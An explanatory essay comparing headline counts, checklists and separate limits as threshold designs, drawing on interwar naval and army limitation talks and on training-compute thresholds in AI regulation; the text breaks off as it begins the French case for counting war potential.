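# Single-number and multi-factor thresholds in arms control and AI compute regulation

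## What a threshold measures and what it is for

Treaties that limit weapons and laws that regulate artificial intelligence often rely on a single number. The peace treaty of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 officers and men. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries extra risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, while California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The drafters of the treaty were worried about Germany's ability to attack its neighbours, and the drafters of the AI laws about the harm that a very capable model could do. Nobody can count either of those, though soldiers and operations are fairly easy to count. There is an old dispute in disarmament, and a recent one in AI policy, about how well a number can stand in for the danger that worries drafters, and when they should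 add further numbers or leave room for judgment.

### Metrics, proxies and thresholds

A metric is a quantity being measured, such as warship tonnage, the number of serving soldiers, or the number of operations used to train an AI model. A threshold is the value of a metric at which a legal consequence begins. Most metrics in this field are proxies, which drafters use because they cannot directly measure what matters. Voting laws, for example, use age as a proxy for the mature judgment that legislators want in voters.

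Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, split the drafting of an AI rule into five linked choices: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, at what value of the metric the risk begins, and what to require of models above that value. The order matters because a well-chosen value on a badly chosen metric still catches the wrong models. Diplomats negotiating naval limits in 1921 could have used the same list, with navies in place of models.

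A threshold's metric can be only indirectly related to the risk it is meant to limit. For AI, Heim and Koessler describe three links between training compute and risk. The amount of computation used in training correlates with the model's loss (a score of how badly it predicts data), loss correlates with what the model can do, and what it can do correlates with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so the correlation between compute and risk is weaker than any of them. As a hypothetical example, if every link had a correlation of 0.9, and each quantity depended on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

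### Four designs

Drafters have four basic ways to turn measurements into a rule.

- A headline count takes one total as the measure of strength. The load plate in a lift works like this: 630 kg, whoever is inside.
- A checklist names several factors and leaves someone to weigh them by judgment, as a scholarship panel does with grades, hardship and promise.
- A weighted index puts several measurements through a fixed formula and gets one score, like a course mark made up of 60% exam and 40% coursework.
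- Separate limits give each metric its own threshold and never add them together. An airline's rule for cabin bags, with a maximum weight and a maximum for each dimension, is of this kind.

The cabin bag also shows how the designs differ. Suppose a bag is 3 kg under the weight limit and 2 cm too long. Separate limits keep it off the plane, because being under one limit doesn't make up for exceeding the other. A weighted index might let it on, since a good result on one measurement can offset a bad one on another, but the airline would then have to justify how many kilos it treats as equal to a centimetre. If the airline limited only weight, length would not matter, and passengers would soon start bringing very long, light bags. With a checklist, the answer depends on which member of staff is at the gate. American courts have the same difficulty with balancing tests, which weigh several factors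 and can give similar litigants different results, whereas bright-line rules give predictable ones.

### Caps, ratios and triggers

A threshold's purpose matters as much as its design. Some thresholds are caps, which nobody may cross, such as the 100,000 men of 1919.

A ratio divides a capability among rivals. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 allotted battleship tonnage to Britain, the United States and Japan at 5:5:3. The metric for a ratio can be a poor measure of strength and still be useful, provided it is equally poor for everyone. Suppose fighting strength equals tonnage multiplied by a quality factor. If the factor is the same for two navies, it cancels out, and a 5:3 ratio in tonnage is also 5:3 in strength. If the smaller navy gets 20% more fighting strength from each ton, the ratio in strength is 5:3.6, and the treaty has given that navy more than its text shows. A negotiator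 fixing a ratio therefore worries less about how well tonnage measures strength than about whether one side gets more strength from each ton.

The third use is as a trigger. Anyone may cross the threshold, but crossing it brings new duties or closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler give two examples from outside AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and does a thorough assessment only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks of its service. Officials use this number to decide where to look, not to mark the point at which a platform becomes dangerous.

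Heim and Koessler want to use training compute as this sort of trigger, an "initial filter" followed by tests of the model's actual capabilities. Their reasoning applies well beyond AI. A crude metric should trigger light, reversible requirements, while burdensome and irreversible ones need a metric that tracks the risk more closely. Other things equal, the stricter the requirement, the higher the threshold should be. They allow an exception for a threshold so high that only a few rich companies ever meet it.

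### False alarms and misses

The ten invented cases in the table below illustrate the case for matching the consequence of crossing a threshold to the quality of the metric. Each has a reading from 1 to 10 on some metric, and the third column gives what a full examination would find. A threshold flags every case with a reading at or above it.

| Case | Reading | Dangerous? | Line at 8 | Line at 3 |
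|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | Rightly passed | Rightly passed |
| B | 2 | No | Rightly passed | Rightly passed |
| C | 3 | Yes | Miss | Rightly flagged |
| D | 4 | No | Rightly passed | False alarm |
| E | 5 | No | Rightly passed | False alarm |
| F | 6 | Yes | Miss | Rightly flagged |
| G | 7 | No | Rightly passed | False alarm |
| H | 8 | Yes | Rightly flagged | Rightly flagged |
| I | 9 | No | False alarm | False alarm |
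| J | 10 | Yes | Rightly flagged | Rightly flagged |

The metric is a decent proxy, since three of the four dangerous cases lie in the upper half, but any line misclassifies at least three of the ten cases. The line at 8 produces one false alarm and two misses. Lowering it to 3 removes the misses but raises the number of false alarms to four.

Doctors face the same trade-off when they set the cut-off for a screening test. *Understanding False Negative in Prenatal Testing* describes a test in which the usual cut-off, 2.5 times the median reading, finds about 90% of affected pregnancies with a false positive rate of 5%. A cut-off of about 0.6 times the median would find nearly all of them, but would also flag almost 70% of everyone tested. Doctors can tolerate many false positives because a positive screen leads to a diagnostic test, not straight to treatment. *Screening for Alcohol Problems*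 makes this point about questionnaires for heavy drinking, but cautions that follow-up examinations use resources that are often scarce.

Now suppose the line is a cap. Let B be the cost of banning a harmless case and M the cost of missing a dangerous one. A cap at 8 costs B + 2M, and a cap at 3 costs 4B. The lower cap is better only if a miss costs more than one and a half times as much as a wrongful ban, and the owners of D, E, G and I will argue that it does not. Suppose instead that the line is a trigger at 3, and that every flagged case goes to a second test, which we assume for simplicity never errs. Eight examinations then clear the four harmless cases and catch all four dangerous ones. This costs less than the cap at 3 if an examination costs less than half as much as a wrongful ban. Because a false alarm now leads to an examination instead of a ban, the drafters can set the line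 low enough to miss few dangerous cases.

Each miss that remains also does more damage under a cap than under a trigger. With the cap at 8, case F is lawful. Its owner can build ten more like it, and a rival who gave up weapons in reliance on the treaty has no ground for complaint. Under a trigger, F is not flagged, but an official who later learns something worrying about it can still order the second test if the law allows it for unflagged cases. If the law doesn't, F is as safe from scrutiny as it would be under a cap. Heim and Koessler explain that under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on criteria such as its number of users, without relying on the compute threshold.

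The third column of the table makes the regulator's position look better than it is. In medicine, as *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* describes, researchers check a screening test against a reference standard, a second and more authoritative finding of who has the condition, and even those standards are questioned. Diplomats who compared fleets in the 1920s had no such standard, since only a war could have provided one. AI regulators have capability tests, which are better than nothing but much less settled than a biopsy.

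### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it ran at that rate for a week.

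For a language model, anyone who knows two facts can estimate the total. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numerical values that make up the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text, counted again each time the model goes over them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain how the two combine. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter so that the next prediction is a little better, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or four operations per parameter. Two and four make six:

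training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The training compute for a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text comes to 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American states' threshold of 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the developer would stay under the European threshold by stopping at about 4 trillion tokens, and would need about 42 trillion to reach the states' threshold.

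Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so it does not measure a model's size. The European Commission's guidelines for developers (2025), which use the same formula, include examples of small models. One with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while another with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took nearly twice as much, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

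The formula is usually a good approximation. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real model similar to the invented one above, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. The formula is less accurate when most of the training text comes in very long passages. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

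A second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed 40% utilisation, these chips would need about 64 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. An outsider who knows the size of a data centre and the length of a training run can therefore check a developer's figure without seeing the model. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two.

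Errors of this size matter only when an estimate is close to a threshold. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move the invented model across either threshold, but a model with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 could be on either side of the European one.

Deciding what to count can matter more than the arithmetic. If a developer has another model write 100 training texts and trains on the best ten, the European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to write all 100, unless the texts are public. They exclude safety testing and failed experiments. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the guidelines count the compute behind all ten, which gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, which gives 10^25, although they admit that a developer could exploit this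 to hide compute. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the merged model is at the European threshold (10^25) or the Californian one (10^26). Neither figure includes inference compute, the operations used when people run the finished model.

### The interwar setting

Diplomats fought over most of these choices between the two world wars. The peace treaties of 1919 and 1920 capped the armies of the defeated powers, at 100,000 for Germany, 35,000 for Hungary, 30,000 for Austria and 20,000 for Bulgaria. The victors took on a vaguer duty. In Article 8 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the new international body for keeping the peace, members accepted that peace required cutting armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety" (quoted in UN Geneva's *League of Nations*). Naval talks took place outside the League, which the United States never joined. The American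 Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, convened the Washington Conference of 1921–22, by the U.S. Navy's account the first major post-war meeting on naval disarmament. A conference at Geneva failed in 1927, another in London reached a treaty in 1930, and naval limitation ended in 1936. General talks, covering all countries and all kinds of weapon, took place within the League and moved more slowly. The historian Ikonomou follows them through a draft treaty of 1923 and the Geneva Protocol of 1924, both of which Britain dropped, to the Locarno treaty of 1925 and a Preparatory Commission that spent 1925 to 1930 on a skeleton text. The World Disarmament Conference took up that text in 1932. It was the largest international conference yet held, according to EBSCO's *Geneva Disarmament Conference*, and by 1934 it had failed to produce an agreement on arms.

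## Counting one thing: warship tonnage and army units in the 1920s

In the 1920s diplomats considered three large plans that limited arms mainly by counting one thing. Five powers signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922, which limited battleships by total tonnage. Lord Esher's plan of the same year would have limited armies in units of 30,000 soldiers, and a Soviet plan of 1928 would have cut each army and navy by a fixed fraction of its current size. Neither plan became a treaty.

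### Existing strength as the starting point

Hughes based his proposal at Washington on existing strength, so each navy would keep its rank as all of them shrank. Delegates could have argued for years over the alternative, which was to work out how large a navy each country needed for its coasts, trade and colonies.

He concentrated on capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, which Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, calls the period's ultimate symbols of military power. Comparing their tonnage also made some sense, because battle fleets existed largely to fight other battle fleets. The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, observes that a count is usually enough when rivals own similar weapons built to fight each other. Comparing unlike forces, such as bombers and the fighters meant to stop them, takes judgment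 about how well one works against the other.

According to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), Hughes opened by offering to scrap 30 US ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain scrapped 23 and Japan gave up 25, including eight it had only planned. The table below compares the tonnage in that offer with the outcome. The last two columns come from the treaty, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Treaty Series, 1924).

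| Capital ships, in tons | Cuts Hughes proposed | Cuts agreed | Kept at first | Eventual cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 846,000 | 771,000 | 525,850 | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 583,000 | 591,000 | 558,950 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 449,000 | 415,000 | 301,320 | 315,000 |

The famous 5:5:3 ratio describes only the final American, British and Japanese fleets scheduled under the treaty. The fleets that the three powers kept at first stood at about 5:5.3:2.9, even after the United States and Britain had each added two new ships and scrapped older ones. The treaty's replacement tables would gradually bring the fleets to the exact ratio by 1942, with 15 American, 15 British and 9 Japanese ships of 35,000 tons each. But any signatory could end the treaty on 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice, so it might end before the fleets reached that ratio.

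France and Italy each received 175,000 tons, which made the full ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. When the French government ratified the treaty in 1923, it declared that the ratios did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests and could not be extended to other kinds of ship.

### Did an unfinished ship count?

Half the American ships in Hughes's offer were unfinished, so the result depended heavily on whether such ships counted as existing strength. Hughes counted them according to how complete they were. The Japanese delegation replied that a ship that could not yet fight was not strength at all.

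The ratio between two navies depended on whether unfinished ships counted. In a simplified example, one navy has ten finished battleships and ten half-built ones, while its rival has seven finished and two half-built. If only finished ships count, the ratio is 10:7. If each half-built ship counts as half a ship, it is 15:8, or about 10:5.3.

Japanese naval planners wanted 70% of American strength because they expected to fight the American Pacific fleet first and the Atlantic fleet later. If the Americans divided ten battleships equally between the oceans, a Japanese fleet of seven would outnumber the first five 7 to 5. A fleet of six would have an advantage of only 6 to 5, and its surviving ships would then have to face the other five. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because he thought Japan would lose a building race against American industry.

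The argument about unfinished ships centered on one battleship, the *Mutsu*, which the Japanese public, including schoolchildren, had helped pay for. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as unfinished, but the Japanese delegation insisted on keeping it. Japan kept the ship, and as compensation the United States was allowed to complete two ships of the West Virginia class and Britain to build two new ones of up to 35,000 tons each. In exchange, the Americans agreed to scrap two older ships and the British four. The final scrapping lists therefore contain 13 unfinished American ships instead of 15, and six unfinished Japanese ships instead of seven.

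This bargain was about quality as much as tonnage. After accounting for the older ships each navy would scrap, the extra pair added 25,200 tons to the American fleet, while the British fleet became 21,500 tons lighter. But both navies now had more of the newest ships. The treaty's replacement tables count "pre-Jutland" and "post-Jutland" ships in separate columns, named after the 1916 North Sea battle. Once the new ships were ready, the United States and Britain would have three post-Jutland ships each and Japan two. The negotiators mainly counted tons, but they also tracked the number of post-Jutland ships, which the ratio left out.

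### What counts as a ton

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. Because that weight changes with what is on board, the treaty defined "standard displacement" as the displacement of a ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with its weapons, ammunition, food and stores, but without fuel or the reserve water for its boilers.

The drafters left fuel out of the tonnage because navies needed different amounts of it. Suppose two cruisers are each limited to 10,000 tons, and one carries 2,500 tons of fuel to cross the Pacific while the other carries 1,000 tons for the Mediterranean. If fuel counts toward the limit, the Pacific cruiser has 7,500 tons left for everything else and the Mediterranean cruiser has 9,000. Excluding fuel gives both the full 10,000.

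That still doesn't make them equal, because the Pacific cruiser needs a larger hull to hold its fuel. Naval Gazing (2018), comparing American and Italian ships, explains that the definition reduced the American disadvantage but didn't remove it. The site adds that no ship was ever in the condition the treaty described. Even so, the 1930 naval treaty, reprinted in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, applied the definition to all surface warships, and the 1936 treaty repeated it.

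Ships already complete in 1922 kept the tonnage their own navies had given them under national rules, and only later ships had to use the common definition. The opening totals therefore combined figures that the five navies had measured in different ways.

A limit on total tonnage alone would also have let a country put 525,000 tons into ten giant ships. The treaty therefore limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to a calibre of 16 inches. A country rebuilding an old ship could add at most 3,000 tons, and only for protection against aircraft and submarines. Britain, the United States and Japan could not fit larger guns during this work. Total aircraft carrier tonnage was limited to 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 81,000 for Japan, again a ratio of 5:5:3.

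### The clause about islands

A ton of battleship counted the same wherever the ship was, but a fleet thousands of miles from a dockyard cannot keep all its ships in action. Suppose the United States has ten battleships and Japan has six, but four of the American ships are always travelling or under repair at distant ports. In a war near Japan, the United States would lose its advantage in tonnage because each side would have six battleships available.

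Article XIX of the treaty preserved much of that handicap. Britain, Japan and the United States agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in listed Pacific territories, or improve existing repair facilities and coastal defences there. For the United States, this covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and island possessions east of longitude 110° east, except those near Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain could still build a base there. Japan accepted the same restriction on its outlying islands, from the Kuriles to Formosa, but not on its home islands.

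The clause on fortifications did much to win Japanese consent to the 60% ratio. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, concluded that the tonnage ratio made a Japanese invasion of the eastern Pacific unlikely, while the clause made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult. Each country was safer at home, and Japan controlled East Asian waters.

Diplomats kept the metric simple and dealt with geography in a separate promise that contained no tonnage figure, though they could have tried to build distance into the ratio, perhaps by discounting ships by their distance from a base. Huntington argues that this kind of bargain is normal, because a state that gives up more of the ratio it wanted must receive something elsewhere. The Washington settlement also included the end of Britain's alliance with Japan and an agreement about China. The tonnage figures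 worked as part of that package, and it isn't clear they would have worked alone.

### Lord Esher's units of 30,000 men

Lord Esher tried something similar with armies a few months later. He sat on the League's Temporary Mixed Commission, a group of individuals whom the League had chosen to study arms reductions. *Disarming Europe*, a press cable that the *New Zealand Herald* printed in July 1922, sets out his plan. The League would fix *Disarming Europe*'s unit of 30,000 men as the common measure and allot each European country a number of units:

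| Units | Men | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 180,000 | France |
| 4 | 120,000 | Greece, Italy, Poland |
| 3 | 90,000 | Britain, Czechoslovakia, Netherlands, Romania, Spain, Yugoslavia |
| 2 | 60,000 | Belgium, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland |
| 1 | 30,000 | Portugal |

Governments would have had six months to make the cuts, and the scale would then have applied for ten years. The 47 units came to 1.41 million men, not counting the armies that the peace treaties had already limited. France would have had 180,000 men, compared with Germany's 100,000.

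When a member of parliament asked whether Esher could commit Britain to an army of 90,000, the Prime Minister answered that Esher neither represented the government nor took instructions from it (Hansard, 1922). Hughes, by contrast, spoke for his government when he offered to scrap his own country's ships.

According to Grey River Argus' *Disarmament* (1922), the commission objected in its report to the League's Council that troop numbers meant little in calculating an army's strength unless one also considered its available material. The Italian and Belgian representatives still thought the plan a useful basis for discussion.

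This objection was much stronger for armies than it would have been for battleships. Under the Washington definition, a battleship's tonnage included its guns, armour and ammunition, so heavier guns counted towards the limit. But when only soldiers were counted, two divisions with the same number of men used the same allowance, even if one had twice as many guns or a regiment of tanks.

Troop counts also left out trained men who had gone home. A unit of 30,000 conscripts who each serve for one year trains 300,000 men in a decade, while a unit of the same size whose soldiers each serve for twelve years trains about 25,000. Both would have counted as one unit on Esher's scale, although the country with one-year conscripts could mobilise a far larger army. In his account of the arms race between France and Germany before 1914, Huntington treats both the peacetime army and the reservists as decisive.

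His account also shows how unreliable rivals' counts of each other's soldiers could be. In 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army was 121,000 men larger than their own, while the French estimated that the German army was 134,000 men larger than theirs. A treaty based on troop numbers would have needed a common definition of a soldier and some way to check the numbers each country reported.

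Hughes could roughly justify his figures by pointing to existing ships, but Esher had no similar basis for his allotments. His scale gave Greece as many units of 30,000 men as Italy, which had several times its population. Each number rested on a judgment about a country's circumstances, so a government that disliked its number had no common rule to argue from.

Even a better scale might have failed without security guarantees. The commission was also discussing a draft treaty by Lord Robert Cecil under which states would defend each other against attack. Cecil thought no government could make large cuts until it was sure of its security. He tentatively accepted Esher's scale as an addition to his own plan. Belgium welcomed Cecil's treaty for its guarantee.

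### The Soviet plan for proportional cuts

In March 1928 the Soviet delegation at Geneva, led by Maxim Litvinov, proposed that states cut their armies in proportion to their existing size, which avoided having to choose a number for each country. States with more than 200,000 men in service would cut their armies by half, those with more than 40,000 by a third, and the rest by a quarter. The countries disarmed after the First World War would form a fourth group with special terms. States would cut navies of more than 200,000 tons by half and smaller ones by a quarter.

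TIME (1929) reported that this would leave the powers exactly as strong relative to each other as before. That is true within a size class but false between classes, as these invented armies show:

| Army before | Cut | Army after |
|---|---|---|
| 210,000 | One half | 105,000 |
| 190,000 | One third | 126,667 |
| 42,000 | One third | 28,000 |
| 38,000 | One quarter | 28,500 |

The army of 210,000 starts out 20,000 men larger than its neighbour and ends up more than 21,000 smaller. Each class boundary creates a jump like this. A graduated scale would have avoided it by applying the higher rate only to men above the boundary, as an income tax can apply a higher rate only to salary above a threshold.

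The Soviet drafters anticipated some evasions. They based the cuts on each army's returns for 1 January 1928, so a government could not move into a lower class by sending men home after reading the proposal. Having more than 10,000 regular officers or 60 infantry regiments also put a state in the top class, even if it had fewer than 200,000 men in service. The cuts applied separately to officers and to trained reserves. Further articles limited weapons and military budgets, which made the proposal less vulnerable than Esher's to the objection about equipment. Unlike the Washington powers, the Soviet drafters included fuel in a ship's standard displacement.

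None of this seems to have much affected the plan's reception. *A New Scheme*, a press cable sent from Geneva in March 1928, reported that the plan had not the slightest chance of being discussed. In April 1929 the Preparatory Commission did agree to consider whether the Soviet plan could serve as a basis for its work, according to the cable *Soviet Proposal*, but nearly all the delegates sat silent when the chairman asked for opinions. Italy's General de Marinis endorsed only the general principle of reducing arms, provided that everyone else reduced theirs too. TIME reported that the American and British representatives were scathing in private and believed the Soviet government had made the offer in bad faith.

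Litvinov had met the same reaction when he proposed total disarmament in 1927, and another report in TIME says critics called him a hypocrite both times. The great powers had reason to dislike a formula that required the largest cuts from them, but they mostly refused to discuss it because they distrusted the Soviet Union. Their rejection is therefore poor evidence against proportional cuts as a method.

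### Cruisers built to the limit

It is harder to tell whether the Washington treaty, the one plan that governments adopted, reduced competition or just moved it elsewhere. Critics of such treaties often argue that when diplomats limit one quantity, states compete in another, and the best evidence for this is the treaty cruiser.

Hughes had wanted to limit the total tonnage of smaller warships in the same 5:5:3 ratio. Because of its commitments across the empire, Britain asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers, against 300,000 for the United States and 250,000 for Japan. The delegates could not agree, so they settled for limits on each ship. Apart from capital ships and aircraft carriers, no new warship could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a navy could have as many as it liked. The British had suggested these figures so that they could keep the large Hawkins-class cruisers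 they were building.

The 10,000-ton maximum for cruisers soon became the minimum that any major navy was willing to build. Under a cap on total tonnage, a navy that builds smaller ships can have more of them. Without such a cap, a 7,000-ton cruiser saved money but earned no extra allowance, and it might one day have to fight a 10,000-ton cruiser. A cruiser of more than 10,000 tons would have used up part of the allowance that navies wanted for battleships, because the treaty defined any warship above that limit, other than an aircraft carrier, as a capital ship.

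Designers working so close to a limit were also tempted to exceed it. Italy no longer pretended to respect the 10,000-ton limit by the time it built its Zara class around 1930. Naval Gazing describes cheating on tonnage as extensive and the Japanese Mogami class as probably the worst case.

Krepon concludes in Arms Control Wonk that the treaty only redirected naval competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and he calls the ten-year holiday from building battleships a "fiction". Competition could move into submarines because the treaty set no limit on their total number. Britain had wanted to abolish them, but France refused.

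### Huntington's case for redirecting a race

Huntington agrees that arms agreements usually redirect competition, but he thinks this can be good. He distinguishes between quantitative arms races, in which states build more of the same weapon, and qualitative ones, in which they replace it with a better weapon. He claims that quantitative races are more likely to end in war, and gives two main reasons.

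In a quantitative arms race, the richer or more determined state pulls steadily ahead, and its rival may decide to fight before the gap becomes too large to close. A new type of weapon shifts the balance of power back toward the rival, because the leader's older weapons lose much of their value. When Britain introduced the all-big-gun battleship *Dreadnought* in the early 1900s, it weakened its own huge lead in older battleships and let Germany restart the race from a much better position.

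The other reason is the burden on society. Building more of everything takes a growing share of a country's money and men, and governments stir up hostility towards the rival to justify the sacrifice. In a qualitative race, countries mostly replace old weapons with new ones. Huntington points out that British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though the navy was introducing a revolutionary ship.

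He therefore argues that a limit on numbers is safer than a limit on invention. If states cannot build more ships, they will try to build better ones, whereas a ban on new types would push them back into building more of the old ones.

The cruisers fit Huntington's general point better than his specific prediction. A table that the Federation of American Scientists added when it reprinted the essay in 1987 classes the Anglo-American naval race as both quantitative and qualitative until 1921, and as purely quantitative from 1922 to 1930. Huntington's argument would suggest the opposite effect from a limit on numbers. This is probably because the treaty capped the size and guns of both battleships and cruisers but capped the total only for battleships, so navies competed in the number of cruisers. On this evidence, competition moves to whatever the rules leave open, which may be quantity as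 easily as quality.

Defenders of the treaty can reply that it largely stopped the race it was meant to stop. The three largest navies finished as battleships only three of the 26 capital ships that Hughes's offer counted as under construction. Britain built its two permitted replacements, but the great powers did not return to building battleships in earnest until the mid-1930s. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) cites the interwar treaties as an example of naval arms control that benefited all sides.

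The three largest navies also did not redirect most of the effort the treaty saved, although the critics' claim, taken literally, would require them to. They gave up about 1.78 million tons of capital ships, enough for nearly 180 cruisers of the maximum size, and built far fewer than that between the wars. This comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because more than half the ships on Hughes's list were old and the navies would have scrapped many of them before long.

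It is uncertain how much of the slowdown the treaty caused. Congress had little enthusiasm for the American building programme in 1921, and Britain was cutting its budget in a recession, so both countries might have slowed down anyway. Even in 1936, according to Arms Control Wonk, American plans did not aim to bring the navy up to its permitted strength until 1942. In the United States, at least, domestic politics often limited building more than the treaty did.

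Huntington also attributes the success to a belief held by many people in 1922, especially in the United States, that the battleship was already past its peak. States find it easier to limit a weapon when they expect it to matter less. The balance lasted until Japan announced in December 1934 that it would withdraw. Huntington blames the withdrawal on the groups that had come to power in Tokyo, who would not accept an inferiority that earlier leaders had tolerated.

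He also notes a difference in British policy that helps to explain why the ratio never spread easily to cruisers. Britain decided how many battleships it needed by looking at other navies, but it claimed to need a fixed number of cruisers, whatever anyone else built, because of the unique nature of its empire. A ratio offers little to a government that bases its needs on its own sea routes rather than on other navies, and Britain and the United States quarrelled over cruisers until 1930.

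## Checklists of national circumstances: the League's search for a fair scale

Britain based its claim to cruisers on its own sea routes, whatever other navies had. Article 8 of the League Covenant gave every member grounds for a similar claim by instructing the League's Council to take account of each state's geographical situation and circumstances when drawing up plans for reducing arms. The drafters did not say which circumstances mattered or how much weight each deserved, and delegates at Geneva spent much of the next decade trying to settle both questions.

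The clause made sense because an equal limit would leave some countries in danger. An army of 100,000 might be more than an island with a strong navy needs, but far too small for a country with the same population, three hostile neighbours and open borders. A Soviet-style proportional cut has a different flaw, since it starts from whatever forces each state happens to have.

The Temporary Mixed Commission, which had discussed Esher's plan, faced a version of this problem when the League's Assembly suggested cutting military spending to its 1913 level. In the League of Nations' *Report of the Temporary Mixed Commission for the Reduction of Armaments* (1923), the commission's members objected that some states' spending in 1913 had been much closer than others' to what their security required, and that the war had since changed Europe profoundly. They wanted each country's spending to be based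 on what it needed for its security, internal order and international obligations.

### Actual and potential strength

Before anyone could compare needs, the League had to find out how strong each state was. In 1922 the Assembly decided that its statistics should cover "full military strength", both actual and potential. Actual strength meant peacetime armaments and defence spending. Potential strength meant above all industrial and economic power, and the delegates thought the last war had proved its military importance. Diplomats came to call potential strength "war potential" and extended it to population, transport and anything else a state could use for war.

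The Assembly then told the statisticians to cover only actual strength for the time being, because it thought this could be done at once. Even that proved difficult. The League sent its tables to governments in March 1923 and had 24 replies by 10 August, but Italy left out its aviation and Poland its military forces. Budgets were hard to compare because governments accounted differently for pensions, demobilisation and colonial spending.

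Leaving out potential also made France look more dangerous than Germany, though French officials thought Germany was the real threat. A table of peacetime forces showed Germany with 100,000 men and France with the largest army in the world after the Soviet Union's.

### The questions of December 1925

The League returned to the subject after the Locarno treaty. The Czechoslovak statesman Edvard Beneš drafted an agenda for the new Preparatory Commission, the *List of questions to be examined by the Preparatory Commission* (1925), and the Council adopted it on 12 December. Winslow (1925), in *The Chargé in Switzerland (Winslow) to the Secretary of State*, forwarded to Washington a letter in which the Council's acting president, Vittorio Scialoja, summarised the questions. In plainer words, the main ones were these:

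- On what factors does a country's power in wartime depend?
- Can a treaty limit "the ultimate war strength of a country", or only its peacetime strength?
- What forms can a limit take on land, at sea and in the air, and what are the advantages of each?
- By what standards can anyone measure one country's armaments against another's?
- Is it possible to tell whether a country has organised its forces for defence or for attack?
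- On what principles could the League draw up a scale of armaments for all countries?
- How can inspectors tell civil aircraft from military ones, and what is a merchant fleet worth in war?
- If the states of one region are secure, can they disarm before the rest of the world?

The question about a scale was the most ambitious. Scialoja listed its factors as "population, resources, geographical situation, communications, vulnerability of frontiers", the time a state would need to turn its peace armaments into war armaments, and its degree of security. Communications covered sea routes and railways. He ended the list with "etc.", so governments could add other factors.

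Time's *The League of Nations* divided the whole agenda into three categories. "Visible armaments" were the forces states already had. "Invisible armaments" were population, geography, industry and the power to mobilise, with special attention to commercial aircraft and chemical factories that a state could convert at once. "Degree of security" was the protection a state could expect from agreements such as Locarno.

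Some of these factors could justify either a larger or a smaller army. A vulnerable frontier clearly justifies a larger one, but delegates could disagree about a large population. One could say that more people need more soldiers to protect them, and another that a populous state can raise a new army quickly and so needs fewer soldiers in peacetime. The same is true of resources, which a state has to defend but can also use to fight.

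It would be unfair to blame Beneš for leaving this open. A British minister told the Commons in April 1926 that the questionnaire was only meant to indicate in broad outline what the commission might have to consider (Hansard 1926). The hope was that experts would turn this agenda into a scale.

### The French case for counting war potential

France cared most about the invisible armaments. A *Daily Express* report from March 1926, archived in New Zealand's Papers Past, claimed that the French government would refuse any scheme that ignored other nations' birth rates, industry and chemical research. *The French Approach to Disarmament Between 1920-1930* (Chirouf, 1988) examines the defence papers that set out the French position more fully.

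In 1926 the Supreme Council of National Defence, an inter-ministerial body dominated by soldiers and technical experts, wrote a definition of war potential for the French delegates. The definition covered a country's people, trained or not, its material and financial resources, and its geography. It also covered what the council called intellectual resources, including the population's traditions and "mentality" and the education of the young.

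The argument for counting all this ran roughly as follows.

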